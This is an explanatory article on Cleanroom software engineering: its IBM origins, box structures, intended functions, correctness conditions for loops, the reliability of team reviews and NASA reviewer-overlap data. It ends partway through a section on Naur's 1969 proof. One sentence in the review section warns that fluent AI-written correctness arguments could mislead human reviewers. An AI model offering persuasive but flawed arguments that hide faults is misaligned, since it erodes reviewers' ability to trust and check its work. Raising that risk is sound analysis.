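# Cleanroom software engineering: verifying programs by human reasoning instead of unit testing

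## What Cleanroom is and how it differed from ordinary development

Cleanroom software engineering is a method of developing software in which programmers check their code by reasoning about it instead of running it. A small team compares each piece of code with a written statement of what it must do, and passes it on only when the members agree that it is correct. A separate team then runs the code for the first time, on samples of how customers will probably use it. Harlan Mills, a mathematician and IBM Fellow, devised the method in the early 1980s with colleagues at IBM's Federal Systems Division, among them Michael Dyer and Richard Linger. Cleanroom is unrelated to "clean-room design", in which people copy a program's behaviour without access to its source code.

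### Faults, failures and errors

A specification states what a program must do for every permitted input. A fault is a mistake in the code, and a failure is wrong behaviour when the code runs. A fault does no harm until someone supplies an input that reaches it, which may take a very long time. In *Cleanroom Software Engineering*, Mills, Dyer and Linger (1987) report that more than half the faults in IBM's released products would each cause a failure less than once in 1,500 years.

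"Error" is a looser word. Many authors use it to mean a fault, and each project counted errors differently. NASA, for instance, counted corrective changes, and one change might cover several faults. Authors usually give error rates per thousand lines of code, or KLOC (NASA writes KSLOC, for source lines). Mills and colleagues call such numbers "irrelevant and misleading" as a guide to reliability, since users see failures, not faults. Much of the published evidence for Cleanroom, including IBM's own, is nevertheless given in errors per KLOC.

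### Ordinary practice around 1980

Linger's 1993 conference paper, *Cleanroom Software Engineering for Zero-Defect Software*, describes how projects usually ran before Cleanroom. Managers wanted code running early so that debugging could start sooner. Each programmer did unit testing by running small parts of a program on chosen inputs, then debugged by tracing each failure to a fault and changing the code. The team then integrated the parts into components, the components into subsystems, and the subsystems into a system, debugging again at each step. The last round of debugging came when customers used the product.

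In ordinary development, programmers did all of their unit testing in private, so nobody else saw how many faults they found or what they did about them. By the time the larger assemblies failed, the people who had written the parts had often left the project.

Reading code before running it was already common. In an inspection, colleagues go through a design or program together to look for errors, typically by tracing the paths that execution could take. Mills and colleagues say that ordinary projects found about 60 per cent of their faults before first execution, and claim more than 90 per cent for Cleanroom. They also present the method as an evolutionary step. For years, good teams had written their designs in notations that no machine could execute, so they had to check them by reading.

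This description of ordinary development comes from people with a stake in replacing it. Linger ran the IBM centre that taught Cleanroom, and Mills founded a company that trained teams in it. They called all other development "craft-based", and they had little reason to dwell on the teams that did it well.

### The complaint about debugging

Mills thought private debugging was the weakest part of software development. In *Zero-Defect Software*, Mills (1993) claims that a fix made in debugging creates a new fault at least 15 per cent of the time. He takes the figure from E. N. Adams, who had analysed errors in nine major IBM products, including operating systems and compilers. Programmers kept no public record of their unit testing, so we can only guess whether their private fixes went wrong as often.

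The percentage is also less alarming than it looks. If each fix bred a new fault 15 per cent of the time, and the fixes for the new faults did the same, clearing 100 faults would take about 118 fixes. That is a nuisance, and it does not explain the products which, according to Linger, gained new errors as fast as their makers removed old ones. The weight of the argument has to rest on a further claim, that the new faults are worse than the old. Mills gives a reason to believe it. A programmer looking at a wrong output changes the code until that output comes right, without working out what the changed code now does with every other input. The visible failure goes away and a subtler one may take its place, perhaps in some distant part of the system. He mentions the first optimizing compiler for the language PL/I, on which more than 50 programmers worked for over two years and which never reached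 customers because nobody could debug it. (He cites no source for the story.)

An earlier objection, made by Dyer and Mills (1981) in *Cleanroom Software Development*, is that developers who choose their own early tests know which parts have to work to pass them. They can leave out the other parts, or write them carelessly, and still show progress. The finished system then works on inputs like the ones they tried but is unreliable on the rest.

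### The name and the aim

Chip makers work in a cleanroom, a space that keeps contamination out, because preventing defects is cheaper than dealing with them afterwards. Dyer and Mills borrowed the word in 1981 for a software process meant mainly to "deny entry for defects". The economic case is similar. Philip Hausler, Linger and Carmen Trammell, in an article reprinted in the Software Technology Support Center's *Cleanroom Pamphlet* (1995), say that an error customers find typically costs several orders of magnitude more to correct than one the team finds while writing the specification.

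The term "prevention" is only partly literal. People who must argue for their code in front of colleagues write simpler code and probably make fewer mistakes. But "prevention" also covers finding and correcting faults during team review, which would ordinarily be called removal. The method excludes removing faults by running the program and seeing what goes wrong.

Mills uses an analogy with typing to answer the objection that nobody can write correct code without trying it out. Early typists looked at the keys, got useful work done on their first day, and could not imagine typing any other way. People who learned touch typing got nothing useful done in their first week but ended up faster and more accurate. Mills compares programmers who debug to the typists who looked at the keys. The analogy shows how much he expected of training, though it proves nothing about software. IBM put more than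 10,000 students through a six-course curriculum in program design during the 1980s, with over 60 teachers.

### One increment from start to finish

A Cleanroom team builds a system in increments, each adding working functions that a user would recognise, until the last completes the system. Mills and colleagues describe three projects of 35,000 to 45,000 lines, with typical increments of 5,000 to 15,000 lines. Some later teams used larger increments. A staff of about 50 built AOEXPERT/MVS, an IBM tool for predicting operating problems on mainframes, in increments of 16,000, 50,000 and 41,000 lines, for a total of 107,000.

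Cleanroom development starts with two specifications. The function specification defines what the software must do in all circumstances of use, including mistaken use. Linger and Trammell (1996), in *Cleanroom Software Engineering Reference Model*, give the example of a hand calculator. If the user presses C, 1, 7 and 5, the display must read 175, but if the user presses C, 1, 7, + and 5, it must read 5. Because the same final key produces different results, the specification has to cover the input history as well as the latest input. The usage specification describes who will use the software and in what patterns.

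A plan then divides the functions among the increments. In Linger's example of a small interactive program, the first increment holds little more than installation, signing on and off, and movement between screens. Small placeholder programs called stubs stand in for the functions still to come, so the increment can run on its own.

Cleanroom developers design a program by repeatedly breaking its specification into smaller ones until they can write each as a sequence of steps, a choice or a loop. Beside the code they write its intended function, the mapping from starting data to final data that the code is supposed to compute. They check each level of the design before moving to the next.

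In team verification, the team checks, one control structure at a time, whether the code computes its intended function. They do this before anyone runs the increment, using a short, fixed list of questions called the correctness conditions. The team can check every control structure because the number is finite, whereas an inspection that traces paths can follow only some of them, since even a modest program has too many to count. When code looks hard to verify, Mills and colleagues want the programmers to rewrite it rather than relax the standard of verification. The team must also verify every change made as a result of the review.

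**Hand-over and first execution.** The developers now hand the increment to the certification team, the independent testers, who run it for the first time. A change-control system records every later alteration. While the developers were designing the increment, the testers prepared test cases by sampling at random from the model of expected use. From the results, they estimate the mean time to failure (MTTF), the average running time or amount of use before the software fails. Meanwhile, the developers have started on the next increment.

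In Cleanroom, testers report failures but do not repair them. The developers find the fault, correct it and verify the correction by reasoning, as they did with the original code. The testers then run the software again. If the software fails too often, the testers stop, and the developers redesign the increment and verify it again.

A bad result can also lead the team to change how it works on later increments, for example by holding more reviews or writing its intermediate specifications more formally. As new increments replace the stubs, the testers rerun the early ones together with the new code. The basic structure of the system therefore gets the most testing, which is sensible because a mistake there would be serious.

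### Who may run the code

In the 1981 version, a design engineer created the software and a product engineer certified it by testing from the specification, without seeing the details of the design. Mills later described three teams, for specification, development and certification. Linger and Trammell put the usual team size at five to eight people, with a chief engineer leading each team. The boundaries between teams could shift. In Linger's account, the testers write the usage specification, and on most projects the developers write the function specification.

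The constant in Cleanroom was the rule that developers did not run their own code. According to the article in the Software Technology Support Center's pamphlet, private unit testing is neither necessary nor permitted, but programmers may use the computer to experiment, compare algorithms, measure speed, and find out how the software around their own really behaves. Deciding when an experiment with an algorithm had become a unit test must have required judgement and honesty.

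Cleanroom forbids programmers to unit test their own code. Hausler and his co-authors argue that unit tests exercise only a minute fraction of a program's possible behaviour, while verification covers all of it. That supports verification, but doesn't rule out running a few tests afterwards. They justify the ban more directly by arguing that developers take great pains over their code when they know someone else will run it first, and that the prospect of debugging undermines the concentration that correct code requires. The ban also means that every error that shows up in execution is recorded, from the first run onward, whereas ordinary projects often began counting only after unit testing had removed many errors.

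Cleanroom teams did not always strictly separate development from testing. The 1996 model allows one person to serve on several teams when the project is small, which probably makes the testers less independent. The AOEXPERT/MVS project attached a tester to each development team, although the test group was still the first to execute the code.

### From the first reports to the textbook

The mathematical side of the method is older than its name. Linger, Mills and Bernard Witt described how to verify programs as functions in a 1979 textbook. The first IBM reports on Cleanroom date from 1981 and 1982. Dyer and Mills presented it at a workshop at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in December 1981, when it was largely a plan, initially for products of 10,000 to 25,000 lines. The article in the September 1987 issue of *IEEE Software* brought it to a wide audience and reported its first set of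 industrial results.

Cleanroom had users at IBM, NASA, the US Army and the Swedish telephone company Ericsson, but it never became normal practice, as its advocates conceded in 1994. In 1995, the Air Force's Software Technology Support Center collected their articles for its programmers. It declined to endorse the method and added an essay titled "Why Isn't Cleanroom the Universal Software Development Methodology?"

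In November 1996 the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, published Linger and Trammell's reference model, which divides the method into 14 processes and 20 documents or other products. Mills had died that January. In 1999 his colleagues published a full textbook, *Cleanroom Software Engineering*, which InformIT now lists as out of print.

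Cleanroom teams relied heavily on correctness arguments, which are reasons, in words or mathematics, for believing that code meets its specification. Did reviewing these arguments produce the low error rates that IBM and NASA reported, or did those rates result from able staff, careful specifications and the method of counting errors? Could people also check AI-written software by reviewing arguments for its correctness?

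## How a program is checked against its specification by reasoning

Cleanroom programmers verified code by comparing the mathematical function that the specification called for with the one that the code computed. A function here is a rule that gives exactly one result for each permitted input, and it need not involve numbers. Nobody can make that comparison for a whole system at once, so the teams checked each level of a design before starting the next.

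### Box structures

Cleanroom designers described a system in three forms, called a black box, a state box and a clear box. The hand calculator shows what each one does. In Linger's version, pressing 6 after Clear, 7, 1 and 3 should make the display read 7136, and pressing it after Clear, 7, 1, 3 and + should make it read 6. The black box maps the latest input (the stimulus) and all the inputs before it (the stimulus history) to a response:

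(stimulus, stimulus history) → response

It leaves out everything inside the machine, so designers remain free to choose how to produce the response.

No calculator stores every key that anyone has ever pressed. The state box replaces the history with the data that the machine has to remember:

(stimulus, old state) → (response, new state)

For the digit keys, a designer might keep the number on the display and a flag that is on when the next digit starts a new number. After Clear, 7, 1 and 3, the display holds 713 and the flag is off, so pressing 6 gives 7136. Pressing + turns the flag on, and pressing 6 then gives 6 and turns it off again. (A complete design would also keep the 713 and the pending addition, so that pressing = could give 719.)

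The clear box adds the procedure: if the flag is on, it sets the display to the new digit and turns the flag off; otherwise, it multiplies the display by ten and adds the digit. To the user, all three boxes behave identically. The team checks the state box against the black box by confirming that the stored data always lead to the response specified for the full input history. It then checks the clear box against the state box. A clear box can use components that nobody has designed yet. The designers specify each of these as a black box and repeat the process until no components are left to design.

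Designers still have to find out which data the state box must keep. In *Cleanroom Software Engineering*, the software consultant Garbett (2003) describes a method for this called enumeration. The designer lists all stimulus histories of length one, then those of length two, and so on, and writes down the correct response to each. When a new history leaves the system in the same situation as an earlier one, the designer notes the match and stops extending the new one. The listing ends when every new history matches an earlier one, and the unmatched histories become the basis for the states. When Garbett tried this on a small editing program without separate Save and Quit commands, he found cases that his requirements had missed, such as an automatic save that fails just as the user asks to open another file.

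### Program functions and intended functions

A clear box is ordinary code built from sequences, choices and loops, each with one entry and one exit. Running it takes the program from one data state (the values of all the variables) to another. Mills defines the program function as the set of all pairs of a starting state and the final state the program produces from it. If the program runs forever from a starting state, the set contains no pair for that state.

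One of his examples has three steps, where ":=" means "takes the value of":

```
x := y;  y := z;  z := x
```

Suppose x, y and z start as 1, 2 and 3. The code changes them to 2, 2, 3, then 2, 3, 3, and finally 2, 3, 2. It exchanges y and z and leaves x with the old value of y. Programmers can write this as a single "concurrent assignment", x, y, z := y, z, y, in which every value on the right is a starting value. By convention, any variable missing from the left keeps its old value.

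Programmers write the intended function in square brackets above the code, in the same notation or in English. The code is correct if it produces the intended result from every starting state that the intended function covers, even if it also handles other states. *A Tutorial on Functional Program Verification* (Cheon and Vela, 2010) gives the example of code that computes an average as sum divided by n, with an intended function that covers only positive n. The code also works for negative n, which does not make it incorrect.

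### The correctness conditions

The correctness conditions turn comparing functions into answering fixed questions. In the table below, f is the intended function of the whole structure, g and h are the pieces of code inside it, and p is a true-or-false test.

| Structure | Questions |
|---|---|
| Sequence: do g, then h | Does g followed by h do f? |
| Choice: if p then g, else h | When p is true, does g do f? When p is false, does h do f? |
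| Loop: while p, do g | **Termination:** does the loop always end? **Loop body:** when p is true, does g followed by f do f? **Exit:** when p is false, does doing nothing do f? |

The team must be able to answer yes for every starting state that f covers. The questions for sequences and choices follow directly from how such code runs. The loop-body question is less obvious because f appears on both sides of it.

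Linger gives a loop that works on a whole number x of at least 0:

```
[set odd x to 1, even x to 0]
while x > 1
    x := x - 2
```

The loop terminates because each pass reduces x by 2 and the loop stops once x is 1 or less. The answer to the loop-body question is yes. If x is greater than 1, subtracting 2 leaves a number that is at least 0 and has the same parity as x, so the intended function f gives the same result for both numbers. For the exit question, the test is false only when x is 0 or 1. Since f maps 0 to 0 and 1 to 1, leaving x unchanged is correct.

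Suppose the programmer writes the test as x > 0. The loop still terminates, and doing nothing is still correct when x is 0, but the answer to the loop-body question is no when x is 1. The test is true, so the program subtracts 2 and reaches −1. The intended function f is undefined for negative numbers, so the loop body followed by f cannot produce the required 1. The program stops at −1 whenever x starts odd. Running the program once on an odd number would also reveal this fault, so it is not a reason to prefer reasoning to testing.

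Dunlop and Basili (1980), in *A Comparative Analysis of Functional Correctness*, turn the point about −1 into a requirement that a loop be "closed" for its intended function, meaning that the data never leave the set of states that f covers while the loop runs. If the programmer had written the intended function for all integers, the failure would show up in the exit question instead. Because −1 is odd, f would map it to 1, and the answer to the loop-body question at x = 1 would be yes. The answer to the exit question at x = −1 would be no, because the loop stops there and leaves −1 instead of 1. In both cases, the team has to think of the value −1 to find the fault.

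### Why the loop rule is sound

Cheon and Vela derive the questions by unrolling the loop once. "While p, do g" is equivalent to the choice "if p is true, do g and then run the same loop again; otherwise do nothing". Replacing the inner loop with its intended function f leaves a choice with a sequence inside it. The known questions for choices and sequences then give the loop-body and exit questions.

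This seems circular, because replacing the inner loop with f assumes that the loop is correct. Dunlop and Basili's proof avoids the circle by following the data through a run. If x starts at 7, Linger's loop takes it to 5, 3 and 1. A yes to the loop-body question means that f gives the same result for 7 as for 5, the same for 5 as for 3, and the same for 3 as for 1. A yes to the exit question means that f maps 1 to itself. So f maps 7 to 1, which is the value the loop produced. With X₀ as the starting state and Xₙ as the state when the loop stops, the argument is

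f(X₀) = f(X₁) = … = f(Xₙ) = Xₙ

Termination matters because the chain must have an end. If the programmer replaced the subtraction with an instruction that does nothing, the answer to the loop-body question would still be yes, because doing nothing and then f is the same as doing f. The answer to the exit question would also be yes, but the program would loop forever for every x above 1.

Dunlop and Basili also prove the converse. If a loop is closed for f and really computes f, the answer to all three questions is yes. A definite no therefore means that the code doesn't match the intended function, and no other proof can show that it does.

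### How this differs from proof with a loop invariant

Most formal work on loops uses a loop invariant, a condition that holds before the first pass and still holds after every pass. For Linger's loop, one possible invariant is that x is at least 0 and is still odd if it started odd, or even if it started even. When the loop stops, x is also at most 1, so it must be 1 if it started odd and 0 if it started even. One proves separately that the loop stops, using a quantity that shrinks with each pass.

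*Loop invariants* (2012), a survey of the subject, calls choosing the condition a crucial and delicate step. A condition can be true throughout the loop and still not be enough to prove the result. Dunlop and Basili point out that in a loop much like Linger's, the number never gets further from zero than where it started, but that fact doesn't settle whether the result is 0 or 1. Stavely, in *Toward Zero-Defect Programming* (1999), says he taught the older style for years and found it too tedious for everyday use. Its assertions state facts about the variables, whereas an intended function gives their new values directly.

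Mills's method does not require anyone to invent a loop invariant. Dunlop and Basili prove that a correct intended function f provides one, that f of the current data equals f of the starting data, and that this is the weakest invariant sufficient for the proof. For Linger's loop, it amounts to "x is still odd if it started odd, and even if it started even".

This saves less work than it sounds, because someone still has to write an intended function that describes the loop correctly even partway through its run. Cheon and Vela give the example of a loop that adds up the numbers in an array. Its intended function should be "add to sum every element from the current position onwards". The simpler "set sum to the total of the array" is correct when the running total and the position are both 0, as they usually are before such a loop starts. It is wrong after the first pass, when sum already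 holds the first element and the position has moved on. Dunlop and Basili compare the need for such functions to the need for strong enough invariants. They cite a 1977 result by Wegbreit, which indicates that generalising a loop's specification in this way is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case.

No known algorithm can work out the function of every loop from its code. Ghardallou, Brick and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Relations*, write that loops have always blocked attempts to derive program functions. They propose a method based on relations that hold between the data at different passes through a loop. *The nature of loops in programming* (2025) addresses a different inconvenience by replacing the separate arguments about results and termination with a single relation. Cleanroom teams had neither method and wrote their intended functions by hand.

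### When the intended function is wrong

Suppose the customer wanted the opposite of Linger's loop, returning 1 for even numbers and 0 for odd ones. The programmer misreads the request, writes "set odd x to 1, even x to 0" as the specification and codes the original loop. The loop terminates. Subtracting 2 never turns an odd number into an even one, so the answer to the loop-body question is yes. The answer to the exit question is also yes, because leaving 0 or 1 unchanged agrees with the written function. Every step of the proof is valid, and a machine-checked proof would also succeed, but the program is wrong for every input because the specification misstates the request.

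The team may catch the mistake one level up. If the loop is part of a larger sequence, the team will use the loop's intended function to check that sequence, and will find a mismatch if the sequence's own intended function is right. The top-level specification can only be checked against what the customer wanted. Linger reports that writing a black box often exposed gaps and misunderstandings in the requirements. On one IBM project, the team specified a set of chips as boxes and found several errors in the hardware before running anything. Customers could also object when they tried an early increment.

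Omissions may be harder to notice than reversals. Linger's intended function doesn't cover negative numbers. If another part of the system passes −3 to the loop, the loop stops at once and leaves the value at −3, yet it still passes all three questions. For a whole system, the black box is supposed to cover mistaken and unexpected inputs, but its writers have to think of those inputs.

### One structure at a time

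Linger and Trammell show how a team can check nested code without holding all of it in mind. Here abs(y) means y without its minus sign, and max the larger of two numbers:

```
[set z to max(x, abs(y)) and t to abs(y)]
    [set t to abs(y)]
    if y < 0 then t := -y else t := y

    [set z to max(x, t)]
    if x > t then z := x else z := t
```

The team must answer two questions for each choice and one for the sequence. When it checks the sequence, it ignores the code of the two choices and uses only their intended functions. Setting t to abs(y), and then z to the larger of x and t, does what the top line requires. Linger calls substituting functions for code in this way the Axiom of Replacement. It lets the team check the structures in any order, and verify an early increment before anyone has designed the later ones.

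The substitution is safe only if each intended function lists every effect that matters. Elsewhere in the document, Linger and Trammell summarise identical code as "z := max(x, abs(y))", without mentioning t. That summary is false under the convention that unlisted variables keep their values, because the code changes t. The omission is harmless if t is scratch space, but a colleague who relied on the summary might store a value in t that the code would overwrite.

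Linger's larger example is a procedure that rearranges a queue of whole numbers so that the odd ones come before the even ones. The first loop empties the queue, and a choice inside it sends each number to a queue of odds or a queue of evens. Two more loops put back the odds and then the evens. There are nine conditions to check for the three loops and two for the choice. There is also one for each of the four sequences, one of which contains the three loops while the others are inside each loop, making 15 conditions in total.

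The number of conditions to check stays at 15 however long the queue is, but the number of execution paths doubles with each number in the queue. With 20 numbers, each odd or even, there are 2²⁰ paths, which is more than a million. Linger says teams could check most conditions in a few seconds. They did this aloud in the team review and wrote out full proofs only for especially critical software.

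Writing the intended functions took far more effort than the few seconds spent on each answer. In the IBM product COBOL/SF, which restructured old COBOL programs, the specification text was about four times as long as the design, according to Mills and colleagues. Linger describes a device controller with 40,000 lines of C, of which 30,500 were function definitions.

### Whether the conditions are "scale-free"

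Linger calls the correctness conditions "scale-free". The top level of a huge system is still made of sequences, choices and loops, even if each piece is a subsystem of thousands of lines, so the team answers the same questions. He writes that checking the top level may take longer but requires no more theory. Mills and colleagues claim that the reasoning extends to systems of a million lines. As evidence, they say that very large projects needed little backtracking, but their article gives no figures.

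The claim about the number of questions is right, since no control structure adds more than three. But the answer to a question about two subsystems is only as reliable as the short descriptions that stand in for them, and those get harder to write as the subsystems grow. Mills and colleagues concede part of this when they write that the same function might take three lines of mathematics or 300 lines of English, and that people make more mistakes with the English.

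Stavely shows that an intended function written in plain English can still be checked. His example is a C program that writes a report from a list. The loop takes the first item off the list, adds its description to the end of the report, and repeats until the list is empty. The intended function is, roughly, "add the description of each item in the list to the report". Adding the description of the first item and then the descriptions of all the others adds the description of each item, so the answer to the loop-body question is yes, and reaching it doesn't require defining "item" or "description".

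But the phrase "each item" does not specify an order. Stavely treats the items as a set, which has no order, when he answers the exit question. On that reading, a loop that took items from the end of the list would also pass, and the report would come out backwards. Reviewers who all assume the same order without stating it will not notice that the phrase doesn't specify one.

**Stored and shared data.** The result of a call to a queue depends on earlier calls, as Mills points out, so a function of the current inputs can't describe it. The state box solves this by making the stored data part of the state. The intended function of every piece of code that can alter the data must then describe that change. Pointers make this difficult because two names may refer to the same data, so an assignment through one also changes the value of the other. The COBOL/SF designers used no arrays or pointers,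 only sets, queues and stacks.

**Concurrency.** The question for a sequence is sufficient only if nothing else changes the data between its steps. In Linger and Trammell's example, if another process can change t between the first choice and the second, z may be wrong even though all five answers were yes. They acknowledge that programs with several threads, locks or timing mechanisms need further correctness conditions, and tell each project to work out its own. This weakens the claim that larger systems need no more theory, since large systems are often concurrent.

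Linger and Trammell answer yes to every question in their example, which is correct for ideal integers but not for ordinary 32-bit ones. Those run from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so "t := -y" can't produce the absolute value of the lowest one. Mills warned that software must deal with the computer's operations instead of ideal numbers. When he defines the function of a simple assignment, he includes the illegal cases and writes question marks for their results, but he leaves them out of the rest of his explanation to save time. Reviewers under pressure would probably leave them out too.

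Verifying a call to a library requires knowing what the library does. Linger reports on an IBM layout editor that relied on more than 1,000 functions from vendors and many of the 800 in its windowing system. Testers found 5.1 errors per thousand lines of code in the first increment. The project team attributed all but 1.9 of these to the interface with the vendors' code and to misunderstandings of the windowing system and the C language. When a team has neither a specification nor source code for a component, Linger and Trammell recommend running experiments on it and using only the functions the team understands well. Verifying calls to that component then depends on testing, which shows only what the component did on the inputs tried.

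An unfamiliar programming language can cause the same trouble. One of Stavely's classes wrote its project in Perl, which many of the students were still learning, and the code had more than 20 faults per thousand lines after verification. Code from three earlier classes had between 2.1 and 7.3. Stavely plausibly attributes the difference to the students' inexperience with Perl, since people can't say what a line computes if they don't know the language. The comparison is rough, though, because the students and projects also differed.

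### Rewriting code that is hard to verify

Mills dealt with complicated code by rewriting it until a simple argument could show that it was correct. He and his colleagues trace this idea to Edsger Dijkstra, the Dutch computer scientist who introduced structured programming. By their account, Dijkstra wanted programs to use a few basic control structures, with no jumps to arbitrary places, mainly because that would shorten proofs. Many people who took his advice avoided such jumps but neglected the proofs.

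The COBOL/SF team redesigned many of its programs to simplify their correctness arguments. Mills reports that an experienced group had estimated 100,000 lines for the prototype and that the Cleanroom version took 20,000. Nobody built the product both ways, so the saving attributable to verification is unknown. Garbett found a similar simplification on a smaller scale. His first version of the editing program, adapted from existing code, failed. The code ran to pages of logic, but when he enumerated its input histories, he found only three states. He assumed he had made a mistake, but when he rewrote the program from those states, it behaved like the original.

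Linger and Trammell describe a related technique, state migration, in which designers move stored data into the lowest component that can hold it, so that less code can access it. They recommend redesign where it is cost-effective, but they do not claim that code must be wrong if nobody can verify it. Some complexity comes from the problem or from the need for speed, and rewriting can't remove it.

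Stavely began teaching a simplified version of Cleanroom to undergraduates at New Mexico Tech in 1993. He dropped box structures because his students could specify and verify well-structured programs without them. He treats verification as a way to find faults and does not claim that a verified program is perfect. His students use only as much formality as a point needs. If a piece of code obviously does what its intended function requires, they just say so.

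In an early exercise, students write a program to count the characters, words and lines in a text. They must decide whether to count the beginnings or ends of words, and how to handle the start and end of the input. A poor combination of choices makes the intended functions complicated and the verification long, so students quickly learn to simplify the code. When Stavely tries to verify their first attempts in front of the class, he often fails even though the program works, because the intended function doesn't describe what the code should do.

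Stavely's class projects, which left between 2.1 and 7.3 faults per thousand lines, were done in his own course and produced programs of just under 1,000 lines each. He also timed one of his own projects, a 478-line program that checked class schedules for the college registrar, which took 35 person-hours. Two people spent just over eight of those hours on the verification review. Correcting the faults they found took another four, and no time was spent on debugging.

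Some student groups said they had verified a program that obviously didn't verify. When Stavely asked them about it, he almost always found that they had skipped the verification questions and read the code to see whether it "looked right".

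## How the team review reaches a verdict and how reviewers miss errors

In a Cleanroom review, the development team meets to go through the correctness conditions in turn, normally proving each answer aloud. In the earlier example, where a choice sets t to abs(y), someone might argue that -y removes the minus sign when y is negative, and that otherwise y is already its own absolute value. If everyone agrees, the team moves on. Linger and Trammell require a consensus on every structure and want the specification's writers available for questions.

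The designers should already have verified their own work, so that few faults reach the meeting. When the team finds a fault, it records the fault, assigns someone to correct it, and later verifies both the correction and the surrounding code, in case the change has side effects. The team also reviews any proofs that members have written out.

A review can end in four ways. The team may find no faults, some that need correcting, or so many serious ones that it abandons the review and redesigns the increment. It may also decide that the intended functions are too poor to verify anything against, and revise them first. This last outcome lets a reviewer answer "I can't tell" instead of guessing yes or no.

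### Whether unanimity leaves almost no faults

Linger writes that an error can survive the review only if every member misjudges the same condition. He concludes that the software is "at or near zero defects" when it first runs.

If a piece of code doesn't compute its intended function, the correct answer to at least one of the review questions is no, and one reviewer who says so can stop the code from passing. Such a fault gets through only if every reviewer misses it, so the review is reliable only if reviewers rarely all make the same mistake. The questions don't cover a misstated specification, since every answer can correctly be yes even when the specification is wrong.

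If n reviewers each miss a fault with probability q, independently of one another, the chance that they all miss it is qⁿ. With q = 0.3 and five reviewers, that is 0.3⁵, or about one fault in 400.

Now suppose that one fault in ten depends on an assumption the whole team shares, so nobody notices it, and that each reviewer misses 22 per cent of the rest. Each reviewer still misses 30 per cent overall, but the team misses about one fault in ten, roughly 40 times as many as before. Adding more reviewers with the same assumption would make almost no difference.

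Mills and colleagues claimed that Cleanroom finds more than 90 per cent of faults before first execution. If five independent reviewers together miss 10 per cent of faults, each would miss 63 per cent when working alone. So either individual reviewers were quite weak, or they tended to miss the same faults.

Team members are likely to miss the same errors because they have usually had the same training, worked on the same design and read the same intended functions. If they all forget the limits of 32-bit numbers, they will all accept "t := -y" as a way to compute abs(y) when y is negative.

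Because the proofs are spoken, members also hear an answer before they have worked out their own. The programmer who wrote the code and the chief engineer who leads the team are both in the room, so disagreeing may mean contradicting a senior colleague. Linger says that agreement rests on individual verifications, but none of the four tasks in Linger and Trammell's review process requires members to write down a verdict before the discussion. In a meeting, it is hard to tell whether a member who hasn't objected has checked the condition.

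A persuasive author makes this worse. An author defending Linger's odd-and-even loop with the faulty test x > 0 might say that subtracting 2 never changes whether a number is odd, so the intended function gives the same result before and after. That sounds right, and it holds for every permitted x except 1. Listeners who follow the argument check the step the author mentioned instead of looking for the case the author forgot. Fluent arguments written by AI could mislead reviewers in the same way.

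Fatigue also affects all the reviewers at once. In a good design nearly every answer is yes, and most take a few seconds. After several hundred answers, reviewers probably start to expect a yes.

Linger reports no individual verdicts, so his account can't show how strong these effects were. Meetings can also help, since one person's vague doubt may prompt another to find the fault. Under the unanimity rule, a lone doubter who would lose a majority vote can still block approval, unless they give in to end the meeting.

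### Two readers at NASA

On its first Cleanroom project, NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center recorded how often two reviewers found the same faults. *The Cleanroom Case Study in the Software Engineering Laboratory* (Green, Kouchakdjian and colleagues, 1990) describes the project, about 31,000 lines of FORTRAN for working out which way a satellite was pointing. Two reviewers read each module separately, marked the faults and returned it to its author. They then reread the corrected code, and it went to the testers only when they found no more faults. Most modules took two or three rounds.

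Together the readers found 30 executable faults per KSLOC, and about 10 more in the comments. Only 28.5 per cent of the executable faults were found by both readers, and the rest by only one. Neither reader was consistently better. Green and colleagues reasonably conclude that two readers were more effective than one. But the small overlap is also worrying, because if each reader often missed what the other saw, both probably missed other faults.

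Biologists use a similar overlap, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They mark and release a first catch, then see what share of a second catch carries the mark. Green and colleagues don't apply this method to their readers, so the following estimate is not theirs. Per KSLOC, and assuming that the two readers were equally good:

- Both readers found 0.285 × 30, or about 8.6 faults.
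- Each reader found 8.6 + (30 − 8.6)/2, or about 19.3.
- The estimated total is 19.3 × 19.3 / 8.6, or about 43.

Each reader found 8.6 of the 19.3 faults the other found, or about 44 per cent. If they were equally good at finding all faults, 19.3 is about 44 per cent of the total, so there were about 43 faults. Together they found 30 of these, or about 69 per cent, and missed about 13. The assumption of equal skill has little effect on the estimate, since the total would still be about 40 if one reader had found 25 faults and the other 13.5.

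The compiler later exposed 74 faults and the testers found another 175, about 8 per KSLOC in total. That is below the estimate of 13 per KSLOC, but the testers may have missed some faults. The rereading also complicates the comparison, because the estimate assumes a single round. If the readers had gone through everything twice with equal success, each round would have left about 31 per cent of the faults then present, and only about 3 per KSLOC would have remained.

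So the later rounds seem to have achieved less than the first. The readers may have looked mainly at the corrections, or some corrections may have introduced new faults. The first round may also have removed the faults that were easy to see. The counts below, calculated from the percentages Green and colleagues give for each type of fault, support this last explanation.

| Type of fault | Readers found | Compiler or testers found later | Readers' share |
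|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Data declaration | 168 | 9 | 95% |
| Displays | 53 | 5 | 91% |
| Data use | 283 | 40 | 88% |
| Computation | 79 | 19 | 81% |
| Control flow | 71 | 21 | 77% |
| Interface | 150 | 60 | 71% |
| Data initialization | 44 | 21 | 68% |
| FORTRAN syntax | 35 | 74 | 32% |

People are bad at noticing missing commas and misspelled names, which accounted for most of the compilation faults. These are harmless because the compiler rejects them. Interface faults are more serious, and they are harder to see in a single module because the reader has to know what the other module requires. When some faults are much easier to find than others, both readers tend to find the easy ones. This inflates the overlap between their findings and makes the estimated total number of faults too low.

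These readers went through the lines in order instead of doing functional verification as Linger describes it. They read this way because it was the usual practice at Goddard and the schedule left too little time to train them in another. Green and colleagues thought reading by function might work better. But the readers worked separately, which probably made them more independent than people in a meeting.

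A reader who finds 44 per cent of the faults misses 56 per cent, close to the 63 per cent calculated above. Weak individual reading could therefore explain much of what Cleanroom reviews missed, even if the reviewers didn't make the same mistakes. Five independent readers like this would together miss about 5 per cent of the faults, or about 2 per KSLOC. That would be a good result, but a system of 31,000 lines would still start testing with about 70 faults.

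### A published proof and its readers

More people can read a published proof than can sit on a review team. In 1969 the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur published a short program that arranged the words of a text into lines, with an informal proof that it was correct. According to the usual account in software engineering textbooks, a reviewer noticed a year later that the output normally began with an unwanted blank. In 1971 Ralph London, a specialist in program proving, found three more faults and published a corrected version with a formal proof. John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart reported another three in 1975, including one that could lose the last word of the text.

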